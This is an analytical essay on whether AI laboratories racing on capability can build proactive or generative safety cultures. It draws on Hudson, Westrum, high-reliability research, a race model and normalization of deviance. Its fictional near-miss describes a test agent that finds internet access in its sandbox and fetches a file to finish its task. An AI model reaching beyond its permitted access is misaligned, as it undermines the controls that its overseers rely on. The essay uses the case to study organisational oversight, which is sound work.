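# Can AI laboratories that race on capability reach a proactive or generative safety culture?

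## What proactive and generative safety culture mean

Safety culture is the set of shared habits and expectations that decide how an organization notices, reports and acts on danger. The term entered the professional literature with the International Atomic Energy Agency's 1986 report on the Chernobyl reactor accident, and writers on refineries, railways, airlines and hospitals soon adopted it. *Taming Prometheus* (Silbey, 2009), a sociologist's review of how people use the term, counted more than 2,250 articles that mention it between 2000 and 2007, against 570 in the decade before. The term is now applied to artificial intelligence too. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which proposes regular outside inspection of the leading AI companies, lists safety culture among the slow-changing things that auditors should examine periodically and in depth.

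Patrick Hudson, a psychologist at Leiden University, worked with the oil and gas industry to rank safety cultures in five stages from worst to best, and he called the top two proactive and generative. Whether a company racing to build more capable AI can reach these stages depends a good deal on what the two words mean, and people use both loosely.

### From three types to five stages

The ladder began as a way to classify organizations by how their members handle information. Ron Westrum, an American sociologist who studied accidents in fields such as aviation and healthcare, described three types. In a pathological organization, people hide information or use it in struggles for power, and they punish whoever brings bad news. In a bureaucratic organization, news travels through official channels, if at all. Managers tolerate people who bring bad news, departments protect their own areas,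 and new ideas are treated as problems. In a generative organization, people look for information, managers train staff to bring bad news, and failures lead to inquiry. Westrum attributed these differences to leaders, because staff quickly learn what the people above them care about. He also set a standard for good information, which DORA's *Generative organizational culture*, a guide for software teams, repeats. The information should answer the questions the receiver needs answered, arrive in time, and come in a form the receiver can use.

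In *Achieving a safe culture*, the British psychologist James Reason (1998) compared the safeguards of a hazardous plant to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes in it. An accident happens only when the holes line up. The dangers in a nuclear plant are out of sight, unlike those on a building site, where visible dangers keep people wary. Reason argued that only culture reaches far enough through the organization to open holes in every slice and leave them open. Even the best managers miss some holes, so how they respond to the ones they know of is more revealing. Shortly before Barings Bank collapsed, its London managers noticed that they could not account for tens of millions of pounds in the Singapore office's dealings, and the group treasurer later explained that there had always been something more pressing. Reason's remedy was an informed culture, whose aim he summed up as "not forgetting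 to be afraid". In such a culture, people report errors and near misses because they know where the line between acceptable and unacceptable conduct is and do not expect to be punished if they stay on the right side of it.

In *Safety Culture*, a 1999 conference paper, Hudson placed a reactive stage below Westrum's middle type and a proactive stage above it. He also renamed the middle type "calculative". In *Applying the lessons of high risk industries to health care*, Hudson (2003) admitted that he did this partly because people find it easier to accept that they are calculative than that they are bureaucratic.

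| Stage | What it means | Hudson's motto for it |
|---|---|---|
| Pathological | Managers see safety as a problem that workers cause. Business drives conduct, along with the wish to escape the regulator's notice. | "Who cares as long as we're not caught" |
| Reactive | Managers take safety seriously but act only after an incident. | "Safety is important, we do a lot every time we have an accident" |
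| Calculative | Procedures, thresholds and records drive safety. Managers impose it, and the workforce does not go looking for it. | "We have systems in place to manage all hazards" |
| Proactive | People look for problems and act before harm occurs. Initiative begins to move from the top to the workforce. | "We work on the problems that we still find" |
| Generative | People at every level seek warnings, pass them to whoever can act, and change decisions as a matter of routine. | "Safety is how we do business round here" |

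Hudson thought that a calculative organization could have an impressive safety record. He also thought that no organization could skip this stage, because a proactive organization still uses the risk assessments and reporting systems of a calculative one, though he argued this from logic and had no data on how organizations advance. The calculative stage lacks what he called chronic unease, the suspicion that a year without accidents proves very little. In his account, production and safety always conflict, and people in an advanced culture at least contain the conflict and at best resolve it. Competitors and deadlines therefore don't by themselves prevent a company from being proactive or generative.

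### One near miss at five companies

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models; Brundage and colleagues include systems no more than a year behind the best. Training starts with pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text and other data from an enormous collection and acquires broad knowledge. In reinforcement learning, which follows, the developer sets the model tasks, scores its attempts and adjusts it towards whatever scored well. This is how models learn to work as agents, carrying out long jobs with tools such as a web browser or a command line. Developers usually use a new model inside the company before releasing it to customers, and Brundage and colleagues point out that a model can do damage even if it never reaches the public. Racing means developing under the expectation that a delay will give a rival a lasting advantage.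 Two companies can compete hard without racing in this sense if each believes it could make up a lost month.

The responses below apply Hudson's descriptions to a fictional case. A developer tests a new agent in a sandbox, an environment meant to have no internet connection, but someone has got a setting wrong. Overnight the agent discovers that it can reach the internet, fetches a file from a public website and completes its task. Nothing breaks and nobody outside the company notices. An engineer reads the log the next morning, nine days before the model's release.

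At the pathological company, the engineer keeps quiet about the problem because the last person to delay a release lost her project. If the engineer's manager hears about the problem anyway, he wants to know who else has seen the log.

At the reactive company, the manager has the setting corrected and everyone moves on because no harm was done. If the agent had wrecked somebody's server, the company would have held an emergency meeting, reprimanded whoever misconfigured the sandbox, and added a rule against that exact mistake.

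At a calculative company, the engineer reports the event on a standard form. A risk team scores it below the threshold that would delay a release. The score goes on a dashboard, and a ticket goes to the team that maintains the sandboxes, with a due date after the launch. Everyone has followed the policy. This fits the descriptions Hudson wrote for the oil industry, in which companies at this stage produce plenty of graphs and statistics without follow-up, and action lags behind knowledge.

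Safety staff at the proactive company routinely look for gaps, so they may already have found this one. If they missed it, they treat the harmless escape much as they would a harmful one. By evening they have checked every other sandbox and begun to ask why the agent looked for a way out. The head of safety wants the release to wait, the head of product objects, and this time safety wins. In Hudson's descriptions of the proactive stage, safety takes priority over production, "which leads to incompatible goals" like these, and managers make time and money available for improvements before anyone gets hurt.

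At the generative company, the engineer stops the run herself and tells the teams that build the sandboxes, train the model and plan the release. The plan's owners change it that afternoon without having to be persuaded, because they regard an agent that escapes its sandbox as a defect in the product they are about to ship. Other teams hear what happened within days. If six months pass without a similar report, people start to wonder whether they have stopped noticing such problems.

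FIXED: Proactive and generative companies both deal with the escape, but the proactive company's response depends on particular people who push against the normal course of work with senior management's backing. Hudson warned that when such a champion leaves, there is often nobody to continue the effort. To tell the two kinds of company apart, an outsider might ask what would have happened if the head of safety had been on leave and the release had been due the next day.

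The generative stage is also harder to recognize from a checklist, because there is no standard template to copy or inspect against. Hudson observed that calculative organizations look much alike whatever they make, while each generative organization arranges itself around its own tasks.

### Placing an organization on the ladder

Hudson's own instrument is a large table whose columns are the five stages and whose rows are aspects of working life, such as communication, attitudes, the standing of the safety department and behaviour on site. Each cell holds a short description, and an assessor picks the column that best matches the workplace. Hudson called the table a reliable discrimination test but gave no figures for its reliability. Others have turned the stages into scores, as *Methodology for the Determination of a Process Safety Culture Index* does for industrial plants. Staff surveys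 are the most common tool, but Silbey objects that they gather individual attitudes at one moment. Many researchers would call those attitudes safety climate and treat them as a surface sign of culture. Brundage and colleagues want auditors of AI companies to have staff interviews and governance records as well.

There is little evidence on how well an organization's place on the ladder predicts accidents. Hudson's 1999 paper includes a curve on which accidents fall as culture matures, but the curve is a sketch that isn't based on data. *Investigating employee perceptions of a framework of safety culture maturity* (Hudson, Parker and Lawrie, 2006) examines how employees see the framework. This helps show whether the descriptions seem accurate to people who work in such organizations, but a description can seem accurate without predicting accidents.

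Hospital studies come closer to a test. Amy Edmondson compared eight hospital units and found that the highest-reporting unit recorded about ten times as many errors as the lowest. Reports were most common where nursing managers encouraged open discussion, which fits Westrum's idea that culture governs the flow of information. The comparison cannot show that the open units were safer, because nobody knows how many errors went unreported in the others. A unit that moves up the safety culture ladder may also look less safe because it reports more errors. A 1986 study linked cooperation among intensive-care staff to lower patient mortality, but a follow-up study did not confirm the link.

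An improving safety measure can also mislead. In March 2005 an accident at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured more than 170. Silbey, drawing on the later inquiry, recounts that BP had judged its safety largely by rates of individual injury, such as slips and falls. Because those rates were improving, managers wrongly concluded that the dangers in the plant's design and maintenance were under control as well. A rung on the ladder therefore describes conduct, and the available studies do not justify using it to predict accidents.

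### Silbey's objection

Silbey's main complaint is that managerial accounts of safety culture leave out power: who sets the timetable, who profits, and whose warnings superiors believe. She found hardly any reference to conflict or inequality in the writing that promotes safety culture. Much of the literature, she argues, treats culture either as an attitude that causes safe behaviour or as something managers can engineer. In her view, culture emerges from everything people do at work, and nobody can create it on demand.

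Silbey cites the 1984 disaster at Union Carbide's pesticide plant in Bhopal, after which an industry spokesman pointed to differences in "safety culture" between the United States and other countries. Eight months later, the company's sister plant in West Virginia had a similar accident. She also cites Texas City, where BP named worker fatigue as a root cause and the inquiry panel traced the fatigue to a policy of meeting production needs through routine overtime instead of hiring more staff. In both cases, the explanation shifted responsibility towards people with little say over how the plant ran. Silbey puts more trust in rival centres of power, such as unions, regulators, courts, and insurers who lose money when things go wrong.

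Part of this criticism does not apply to Hudson and Reason. Hudson treats blaming the workforce as a symptom of the lowest stages on his ladder, and he wrote that where the problem lies with management "there is little hope". Reliability researchers have also taken conflict into account since Silbey wrote. Roberts's *Advancing Organizational Reliability* introduces a collection in which Peter Madsen and Vinit Desai describe continuous bargaining over which goal comes first, with incentives that reward both efficiency and safety. In the same collection, John Carroll asks readers to look at organizations through a political lens as well as a cultural one.

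That answers the charge of ignoring conflict, but it does not explain how the weaker side ever wins in the bargaining. On that question, Silbey's point seems to stand. At an AI company, the weaker side is more likely to be a well-paid researcher who thinks a release should wait than an exhausted refinery worker, but someone else still decides when the release happens.

### High-reliability organizations

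A high-reliability organization runs hazardous operations for long periods with far fewer serious accidents than its exposure would suggest. The idea came from the University of California, Berkeley, in the mid-1980s. Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, soon joined by Karl Weick, became interested in the growing number of catastrophes that seemed to them to come wholly or partly from the way organizations worked. They began by studying three organizations that were prone to failure but had not failed: flight operations on the US Navy's Nimitz-class aircraft carriers, the Federal Aviation Administration's air traffic control system, and the Diablo Canyon nuclear power plant in California.

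Roberts concedes that the field never agreed on a definition of a high-reliability organization, so she uses six criteria from Rochlin. Such an organization must stay reliable to be allowed to operate at all, and it must also perform at a high level. It cannot easily trade a little safety for a little more capacity. It avoids trial and error in its main task, "for fear that the first error will be the last trial". It has to manage complex technology in real time, through events that nobody can fully specify in advance. People notice its lapses and complain almost at once.

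Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe later condensed the research into five principles. The first is preoccupation with failure, which means staff treat a small lapse as a symptom of something larger. The second is reluctance to simplify, which means they distrust simple explanations. The third, sensitivity to operations, means paying close attention to what the front line is currently doing. The fourth, commitment to resilience, means practicing how to contain errors that get through. The fifth is deference to expertise. In an emergency, the organization moves decisions to whoever knows most, whatever their rank, though it may be strictly hierarchical on an ordinary day.

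The theory is based mostly on organizations that researchers already believed to be reliable, as Roberts acknowledges. Researchers list the features they find there, but the list cannot show whether organizations with worse safety records have the same features. The model has also been hard to copy. Chassin and Loeb (2013), in *High-Reliability Health Care*, set out a framework for judging how far hospitals have come towards high reliability, and reported that no hospital or health system had achieved consistent excellence throughout.

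Hudson treated the high-reliability organization and the generative stage as more or less the same thing. They overlap, but the first label depends on an organization's record under demanding conditions and the second on how its people handle warnings, so an organization can earn one without the other. Silbey draws on Scott Sagan's research in declassified files on American nuclear weapons. There had never been an accidental nuclear detonation, but Sagan found repeated near misses, broken protocols and rival services that kept embarrassing information to themselves. In 1968 a bomber carrying four nuclear bombs crashed near Thule in Greenland, and the conventional explosives in all four went off. The bomber was in the air as part of a deliberate policy of redundancy, which high-reliability theory recommends.

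Conversely, a young organization might handle warnings in a generative way for years before its record was long enough to prove high reliability. The distinction matters a great deal for frontier developers, because the conditions that researchers attach to high reliability, such as a technology that changes slowly, apply to a generative culture only if the two are the same.

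## The argument that racing rules out the top of the ladder

If Hudson was right to equate the generative stage with high reliability, a generative culture needs whatever high reliability needs, and a laboratory in a race seems to be short of it. The pessimistic argument about AI laboratories goes like this:

1. In hazardous work, an organization can become proactive or generative only if it organizes itself as high-reliability organizations do.
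2. Organizing that way requires a stable technology, slack and freedom to halt work. A stable technology changes slowly enough for people to know and rehearse the ways it fails. Slack is time, staff, money or attention beyond what current output requires.
3. Laboratories that race on capability lack all three.
4. Therefore these laboratories cannot become proactive or generative.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to reject at least one of the first three lines.

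"Cannot" is ambiguous, though. The strong reading is that no laboratory can have a proactive or generative culture while it races, even briefly. The weak reading is that racing makes such a culture unlikely, and short-lived where it does appear.

The strong reading would be false if even one laboratory raced, routinely looked for problems before they caused harm, and held back releases when it found them. If a company in another industry became highly reliable while its technology changed every year, premise 2 would be false as it stands, and the conclusion would lose its support. That would still not prove that an AI laboratory could do the same.

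A single counter-example would not refute the weak reading, because unlikely things sometimes happen. To refute it, someone would have to compare many racing organizations with similar ones outside any race, and find that both groups become proactive about as often and stay that way about as long. There are too few frontier developers for that. A more practical test is to watch a laboratory with proactive habits when a rival pulls ahead. If the habits last through several such episodes, the weak reading starts to look wrong.

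Neither test works if defenders of the argument can say that any laboratory that waited for safety reasons was never really racing. Whether a laboratory is racing depends on what its leaders expect to lose by waiting. An assessor should therefore use the leaders' plans and statements to decide whether it is racing before looking at how they treat safety.

### What the study of reliable organizations can support

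Premise 1 joins two traditions that developed separately. Westrum and Hudson sorted organizations by how people treat information and warnings. The Berkeley researchers, as Bourrier (2011) recounts in *The legacy of the theory of high reliability organizations*, noticed that some hazardous organizations were doing far better than Charles Perrow's theory of accidents implied, and went to see how they managed it. Perrow, a sociologist, had argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that serious accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in complex ways and leave operators little time to react.

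The group had no plan to move anyone up a ladder. Rochlin wrote that "making things work better was not the reason for our being there." He worried that the high-reliability label implied an absolute standard of performance, and suggested that "reliability-seeking" might have been a better term. The group did study culture, but the introduction to *NASA Cultures* notes that La Porte called organizational culture a "slippery concept".

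The traditions do overlap in one respect. According to Bourrier, the researchers found their hosts unusual in their habit of doubting whether existing policies and practices would ever be enough. That is very close to Hudson's chronic unease, and it is probably the best support for premise 1. But the resemblance is between attitudes, and people could have the same attitude without an aircraft carrier's technology, staffing or schedule.

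The larger difficulty, which Roberts concedes, is that the researchers mostly picked organizations they already believed to be reliable. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009), in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, object that this is selecting on the dependent variable, or choosing cases by the outcome the study is supposed to explain. An organization's good safety record does not show that its practices produced the record or would work elsewhere.

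A sample of successes can still provide evidence about necessary conditions. If researchers chose reliable organizations without regard to their technology and found that every one had a stable technology, that would be some evidence that reliability needs stability, and one exception would refute the claim. But Bourrier writes that the Berkeley group deliberately chose organizations with the properties its members believed a high-reliability organization should display, and never intended to take a large sample. The organizations may therefore share some features because the researchers selected for them.

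There were also very few cases. Besides the carriers, air traffic control and Diablo Canyon, Bourrier lists only a Californian utility's electricity operations. All four were American, and none risked losing customers to a faster competitor. Because they share so much, nobody can tell which shared features mattered.

Later users still treated the description as a standard. After the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board examined three organizations that manage high risk successfully. Boin and Schulman (2008) report in *Assessing NASA's Safety Culture* that the board used the high-reliability organization as its benchmark and concluded that NASA lacked the characteristics that could have prevented the disaster. But Bourrier points out that the founders of high-reliability research had never considered NASA a high-reliability organization. Comparing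 one failure with a few successes shows that they differ, but not which differences caused the accident.

Leveson and colleagues give the pessimist some support. They point out that the organizations in the original studies had well-understood technology and room to delay, and they doubt that companies which must compete on innovation can easily copy their practices. But they also think there are other ways to be safe. Engineers can remove a hazard, replace a dangerous material or separate parts of a system so that a fault cannot spread. They also insist that safety and reliability are different properties. The Mars Polar Lander crashed although its landing legs, software and engines all did what their designers had specified, because nobody had accounted for how the legs and the software would interact. A developer could follow this advice and listen carefully to its engineers without operating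 anything like the aircraft carriers in the original studies.

Premise 1 also claims more than Hudson did, because his equation leaves the proactive stage open.

Part of the argument does not depend on premise 1. Proactive managers spend time and money on problems before anyone gets hurt, so they need some slack. Someone must also be able to stop the work, or finding a problem the day before a release achieves little. These two requirements follow from what the stages mean, but the need for a stable technology does not. The engineer at the imaginary generative company stopped the run and warned the other teams, and neither action depended on how old the technology was.

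### A model of the race

Someone could doubt premise 1 and still expect racing to erode safety. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives a simple reason why. In its model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability, c, with every value between 0 and μ equally likely. Each team also chooses a level of precaution, s, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). The team with the highest c − s wins, so precautions slow a team down.

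The winner's AI then works safely with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity, or how much the team minds losing. Enmity ranges from 0, where the team does not care who wins, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing only its own choice. They begin with the case in which no team knows any team's capability, including its own. All the teams choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. Suppose one team cuts its precautions by a tiny amount, ε.

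- Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth s × e more to it than letting a rival win, so it expects to gain εse/μ.
- It would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case it now runs an extra risk ε of disaster. This costs it ε/n.

The team goes on cutting while the gain exceeds the cost. The two are equal when se/μ = 1/n, which gives

s = μ/(ne),

with a cap at 1, since precautions cannot be more than complete.

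If μ and e are both 1, two teams settle at s = 0.5 and five teams at s = 0.2, so the chance of disaster is 50% with two teams and 80% with five. More teams raise the risk because a team in a crowded race will probably lose. The extra risk from cutting precautions matters to a team only if it would have won anyway, which happens one time in n, while the gain from the cut is as large as before. Enmity matters just as much. If e falls to 0.5, two teams take full precautions and five teams settle at s = 0.4.

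The race is more dangerous when teams know how capable they are. With μ and e still at 1, the chance of disaster rises to two thirds with two teams and five sixths with five if each team knows its own capability, or if every team knows everyone's. AI companies publish their models' test scores, so they are probably closer to these cases than to the one in which no team knows any team's capability.

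Nobody has measured μ or e for real companies, so the percentages illustrate a mechanism and are not forecasts. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that they left out several refinements, such as teams that dislike some rivals more than others, uncertainty about how safe a project is, and a race that unfolds over time. The model also covers only one race, whereas a real developer can lose one release and win the next. It assumes that precautions always slow a team down, though customers might well pay more for an agent that does not delete their files. It also leaves out regulators, courts and insurers.

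The model leaves out staff, which is its most important omission for a question about culture. Each team is a single decision-maker who picks s, so there are no engineers to raise warnings or managers to ignore them. A low s is therefore not the same as a low rung on Hudson's ladder. A company could discuss every danger frankly, pass each warning to the right person, and still take the risk because it feared a rival more. Hudson would not call that company generative, because its warnings never change the decision, but better communication wouldn't fix that.

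The model also doesn't support the strong reading. When μ is at least n × e, the teams take full precautions even though they are still competing for a single prize, because skill then matters so much that cutting corners isn't worth the risk.

### Drift without a decision

Teams in the race model know what they are giving up, but *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about organizations in which nobody thinks they are giving anything up. In normalization of deviance, people come to accept a breach of a safety norm because no disaster has followed it. The sociologist Diane Vaughan developed the idea in her study of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch in January 1986. The managers who approved the launch believed it was safe.

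Barkett and colleagues take four mechanisms from this literature and argue that all four are at work in AI laboratories.

- **Production pressure** shifts the burden of proof. At NASA, engineers had once needed to show that a flight was safe, but by 1986 anyone who wanted to stop one had to show that it was unsafe. At an AI company, the person who asks for another month of testing may be in the same position.
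- **False assurance from prior success** turns the absence of disaster into evidence of safety. Shuttle engineers had documented erosion in the seals of the booster rockets for years, and each safe return made the next approval easier. In AI, a model passes its tests, nothing terrible follows its release, and people conclude that the model and the tests were both good.
- **Structural secrecy** is the ordinary way in which specialization and hierarchy keep information from people who need it. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which had a partial meltdown in 1979, operators handled small faults through informal workarounds that nobody analysed. At a laboratory, a safety team may write up a finding that never reaches the people planning the release.
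- **Erosion of independent oversight** happens as a regulator comes to trust and rely on the industry it regulates. The example is Boeing's 737 MAX, two of which crashed in 2018 and 2019 after Boeing employees had done much of the certification work themselves. AI developers largely write and enforce their own safety policies.

This account fits the calculative stage well. Barkett and colleagues argue that a company can complete every safety process it has and still drift, because the drift happens inside those processes. The risk score stays below the threshold partly because people have become used to the risk being scored. Drift would also explain why a proactive culture might not last. Each release without an incident gives staff a little less reason to be uneasy, and in a race somebody always wants to use the time they spend on their concerns for other work.

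The evidence supports less than the account claims. Barkett and colleagues chose their three disasters because investigators had documented them so thoroughly. They acknowledge that such cases can show how the mechanisms operate but not how often they end in failure. The Berkeley group studied only successes, so neither sample allows a comparison of successes and failures under similar pressure. Barkett and colleagues also cite a review of 33 studies that found normalization of deviance in oil and gas, nuclear power, aviation, healthcare and rail. If it is that common, many organizations must live with it for years without a catastrophe, and finding it in a laboratory would do little to predict whether that laboratory will have one.

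*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar argument from past disasters to AI. It warns of permanent rush, incentives that reward the wrong things, and merely symbolic compliance. It also gives an example of false assurance: Boeing told regulators that a new subsystem on the 737 MAX had already performed well on a military tanker, although the airliner's version differed in important ways. But this paper also draws its lessons from failures, so its examples make the mechanism more believable without showing how much it raises the risk.

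Barkett and colleagues concede that "consistency is not proof". Safety researchers have left the laboratories, and the laboratories have rewritten their safety policies, but both facts fit an organization that is learning under difficult conditions as well as one that is drifting. To tell learning from drift, Barkett and colleagues propose collecting successive versions of each company's policies and coding the direction of every change. If the company is learning, changes should follow new safety information, and thresholds should become clearer or stricter. If it is drifting, changes should follow competitive events, such as a rival's release, and the wording should become more permissive.

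This test is sensible and can be run on the published policies, but it may not clearly separate the two explanations. In a fast race, a rival's launch and a new safety finding can come in the same week. A company may also loosen a rule because it has learned that the rule was pointless. Researchers would need to know the reasons people gave inside the company, and published policies rarely include those.

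Even on its own terms, the paper supports only the weak reading. Barkett and colleagues call laboratories "structurally predisposed" to drift, but recommend safety teams whose authority to delay a release does not depend on the managers who want to ship it. The recommendation would make little sense if a racing laboratory could not improve. They also admit that people in AI are far more aware of such dangers than their counterparts at NASA or Boeing were at a comparable stage, though they doubt that awareness is enough.

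### The time it takes

David Manheim had earlier argued that AI companies would find a safety culture hard to build for reasons that have little to do with racing. Such a culture usually depends on agreement about what the dangers are, which AI lacks. People stay careful when failures happen in front of them or might hurt them personally, but many of the harms that worry AI researchers are rare, lie in the future and would fall mostly on others. Other industries maintain caution through routines such as checklists and drills, but it is difficult to rehearse an accident that nobody can describe. AI companies also inherited habits of openness from universities and of haste from start-ups, and such habits are hard to change. Manheim saw some promise in outside audits and in red-teaming, where testers attack a system to find its weaknesses, because both give people something regular to do.

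Building a safety culture is slow even with the right routines. Genesis Health System, a hospital group in Iowa, says it took about eight years to bring down its rate of serious safety events. Hospitals also start from an easier position, because their staff can see the harm and want to prevent it. According to Barkett and colleagues, no frontier laboratory is much more than a decade old. A laboratory that began a similar effort now would train several generations of models before finishing, and researchers who disliked the new caution could leave for a rival and take their knowledge with them.

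This argument does not depend on premise 1, premise 2 or any high-reliability research. It does depend on how long the race lasts, because eight years is a much bigger problem in a five-year race than in a twenty-year one. A company that builds the culture while it is small also has less to undo than an old hospital group, but it would have to keep that culture while hiring thousands of people.

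## Whether high reliability needs a stable technology

The pessimistic argument assumes that high reliability requires a stable technology, while frontier AI models change several times a year. Whether that settles the matter depends on what "stable" means. Researchers use the word for at least three things:

- Slow change: the equipment and methods stay much the same for years.
- Known causes: people understand the system well enough to say what would make it fail.
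- Repetition: people perform the same operation so often that they learn how frequently it goes wrong.

A technology can have some of these without the others. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone worked out how it relieves pain, so they had slow change and plenty of repetition but didn't understand the causes. Engineers who design a bridge in a new shape have no earlier examples of it to learn from, but they know what would make it collapse.

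### Two carriers in the Pacific

*The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987) described flight operations on American aircraft carriers. The researchers followed two ships, the Carl Vinson and the Enterprise, under four captains, from training off California to the South China Sea. Roberts also watched the first sea trials of a third carrier. Their project had begun only in the mid-1980s, so they had observed for a few years at most.

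Roberts later explained that the group studied how the organizations worked at the time because its members knew little about the past. Each organization had taken many years to perform so well. In the 1930s, air traffic controllers tracked planes with maps, blackboards and boat-shaped weights, and had no direct radio link to the pilots. The researchers arrived after most of this learning, so they could not see how reliable an organization is while its technology is new.

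Carrier crews repeated the same operations a great many times. When a plane lands on a carrier, its tailhook catches a cable stretched across the deck, and machinery below absorbs the pull. For every landing, crews set four separate engines to suit the plane's weight and speed. An engine set for too heavy a plane can tear the hook out, and one set for too light a plane can let the aircraft roll off the end of the deck into the sea. Crews make between 600 and 1,000 of these settings on a busy day, while as many as a dozen people listen in for mistakes. By April 1987 the Enterprise had completed 250,000 landings, or about a million settings, with no record of losing an aircraft to a setting error. Veterans guessed that there had been six or seven serious errors across the whole fleet in twenty years. Rochlin and colleagues put the rate at about one in a million, which nobody could have estimated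 without a huge number of landings.

The staff, by contrast, changed all the time. Half the officers left each year, and almost the entire crew turned over every forty months. Three things preserved the crew's know-how. Chief petty officers, the senior enlisted specialists, spent long careers moving among similar ships. Many officers had served on other carriers. Newcomers arrived continually, so someone aboard could nearly always teach them. Everyone except the most junior was teaching one job while learning another.

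Rochlin and colleagues thought this turnover helped reliability. They saw the usual civilian mixture of stability, routine and lack of challenge as one of the great threats to high reliability, because it makes people complacent. On a carrier, young officers kept questioning how things were done and old chiefs kept defending the existing methods, so the crew regularly re-examined even standard procedures.

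The Navy also changed the equipment after 1946, replacing propeller planes with jets and straight decks with angled ones, and adding radar and a new system of landing lights. No manual explained how to fit these into existing routines, so crews learned at sea. They were cautious, and usually changed a proven method only after some unit had demonstrated and documented an improvement. In the 1980s, operators of sophisticated radar still logged data with grease pencils. Before a deployment, crews spent many weeks handling aircraft one at a time and many more working up to a crowded deck. When the Navy shortened one carrier's preparation by two weeks to save money, the crew had to finish training during a difficult exercise, and the researchers saw the risks rise.

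The carriers are good evidence that an organization can stay reliable while its people and some of its equipment change, but weaker evidence that it can be reliable from the start with a technology that is new to it. Rochlin and colleagues predicted that the Soviet Navy, then fitting out its first large nuclear carrier, would need several rounds of preparation, each perhaps two or three years long, to approach Western performance. They expected some sailors or airmen to die in the process unless the Soviets were remarkably lucky.

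### The objection from uncertainty

La Porte and Consolini gave critics their strongest evidence in 1991, when they wrote that people in high-reliability organizations know "almost everything technical about what they are doing" and still fear that they have missed something. The important kind of stability here is that causes are known. They added that a drive for technical predictability had produced relatively stable processes in each organization. On that account, careful organizations partly bring about slow change themselves, and it need not be there at the beginning.

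Leveson and colleagues quote the same passage to show how unusual these organizations were. They argue that standard engineering can make a system safe fairly easily if people know almost everything about it. The difficult cases are systems that nobody fully understands, and society is rarely willing to wait decades for that knowledge. They also emphasize how slowly these organizations' systems changed. Air traffic control had stayed essentially the same for thirty years, mostly because attempts to modernize it had failed, and aircraft carriers had seen only a few major changes in nearly 75 years.

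Rochlin and colleagues describe the same naval history as repeated relearning. Both descriptions can be right. Jets transformed the work, but the Navy had years to absorb each change and could not upgrade every ship at once.

Three of the same critics, Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), focus on uncertainty in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*. They argue that the danger on an aircraft carrier comes mainly from the difficulty of landing a plane there, whereas much of the danger in the space shuttle came from engineers not knowing how the machine would behave. The shuttle had just over 4,000 safety-critical components and, at any time, more than 3,000 waivers that let it fly with potential problems nobody had fully resolved. Dulac and colleagues also point out that carrier landings have a higher accident rate than many other dangerous activities. If they are right,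 carriers, the best-known high-reliability organizations, owe part of their reputation to how difficult their work looks.

Leveson and colleagues define reliability as the probability that a component meets its specification over a given time and under given conditions, and safety as freedom from unacceptable losses. A nuclear plant of the Chernobyl design has a calculated average of 10,000 years between failures, which makes it very reliable by this definition. A chemical plant can make its product without interruption while it poisons the neighbours. Repetition therefore shows how often a system departs from its specification, but a low failure rate does not establish safety if the specification left out the danger. An AI agent that finishes every task by whatever route works is highly reliable in this sense, and its persistence may be what makes it dangerous.

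All this is a strong argument against copying aircraft carrier practices into a laboratory and expecting the same record. It doesn't prove that reliability is impossible when causes are unknown and the technology changes quickly, because the founding studies included no organization that faced both conditions.

### NASA and the wrong yardstick

The space shuttle is the closest case in this literature to a test with an unsettled technology. Columbia broke up during re-entry in 2003 because a piece of insulating foam had fallen from the fuel tank during launch and damaged a wing. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) lists among the organizational causes the mistake of describing the shuttle as operational when it was still developmental.

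Diane Vaughan, who worked on the board's staff, explains in *NASA Cultures* why this mattered. Engineers kept altering the design and flight conditions were unpredictable, so something unexpected happened to many parts on every mission. Surprises became so ordinary that another one did not look like a warning. Debris damaged the heat-resistant tiles on the first flight, in 1981, and NASA classed the damage as a maintenance problem. Each safe landing seemed to confirm that judgement, as had happened with the booster seals before Challenger.

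That confirmation was weak. Before Challenger, the shuttle had flown 24 times without losing a crew, which was often enough for people to feel that they knew it but far too seldom to reveal a rare disaster. If each flight has a chance p of ending in disaster, the chance of n safe flights in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so n safe flights rule out, with 95% confidence, only risks above roughly 3/n. The shuttle's record was therefore compatible with a risk of one in eight per flight. A million engine settings on the Enterprise, with no aircraft lost, lower the limit to three in a million.

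Boin and Schulman argue that the Columbia board misread and misapplied high-reliability research when it used that research to judge NASA. They conclude that NASA's human spaceflight programme had never been a high-reliability organization and could not be one. The waivers help explain why, because NASA would never have flown if it had insisted on resolving every uncertainty before launch.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board conceded that high-reliability theory was not entirely appropriate for understanding the accident, and found it most useful for describing the culture NASA ought to have. The board's choice of models also suggests that it was not demanding a near-perfect record. Besides two Navy submarine programmes, it praised the Aerospace Corporation, which independently checks Air Force rockets before launch. The board credited those checks with helping to bring the failure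 rate down to 2.9%, against 14.6% for commercial launches. A 2.9% failure rate would be unacceptable on an aircraft carrier. It is also worse than the shuttle's own record of two losses in 113 flights, or about 1.8%, although more risk is reasonable on a rocket without a crew. The board was impressed that people outside the launch programme, free of its deadlines and budget, had found errors in a technology that still failed regularly.

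Boin and Schulman propose assessing NASA as a reliability-seeking organization, one that works towards reliability without having reached it. Rochlin had also considered this weaker term. La Porte seems to have thought that the founding research could help such an agency. In his chapter in *NASA Cultures*, written with voyages to the Moon and Mars in mind, he recommends strict quality assurance, rewards for people who discover and report errors, and oversight by outside bodies.

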